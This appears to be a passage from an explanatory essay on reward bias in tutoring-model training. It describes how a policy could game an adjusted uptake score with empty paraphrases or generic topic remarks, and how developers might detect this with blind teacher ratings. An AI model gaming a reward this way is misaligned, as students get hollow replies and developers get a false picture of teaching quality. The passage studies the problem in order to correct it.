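A policy trained on the adjusted score could also move to strategies that don't repeat the student's words, such as paraphrasing the student without adding anything or making a general remark on the topic, like "Denominators matter a lot when you compare parts of a whole." A classifier trained to tell true replies from random ones would probably still give such a remark a high score, because most random replies come from lessons on other topics. Developers might then need to add further penalties, as Baldo and colleagues' system did during training.

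*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends trying partial corrections when a full one lowers quality. For uptake, developers could select a tutoring model's replies using several values of k, ask teachers to rate them without knowing the scores, and count empty paraphrases and questions about the student's reasoning. If a small k improves the ratings and a larger one lowers them, the larger correction was too strong. If no value helps, subtracting overlap unavoidably removes information about good teaching.

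Checking random answers against gold scores would avoid penalising overlap directly, but experts could hardly supply enough scores. A training run that checked 5% of answers used about 15,000 gold scores, nearly seven times the number of exchanges that the uptake experts rated in their six-month project. Another model would have to supply the scores, and developers would first need to test whether it also overrates copied replies.
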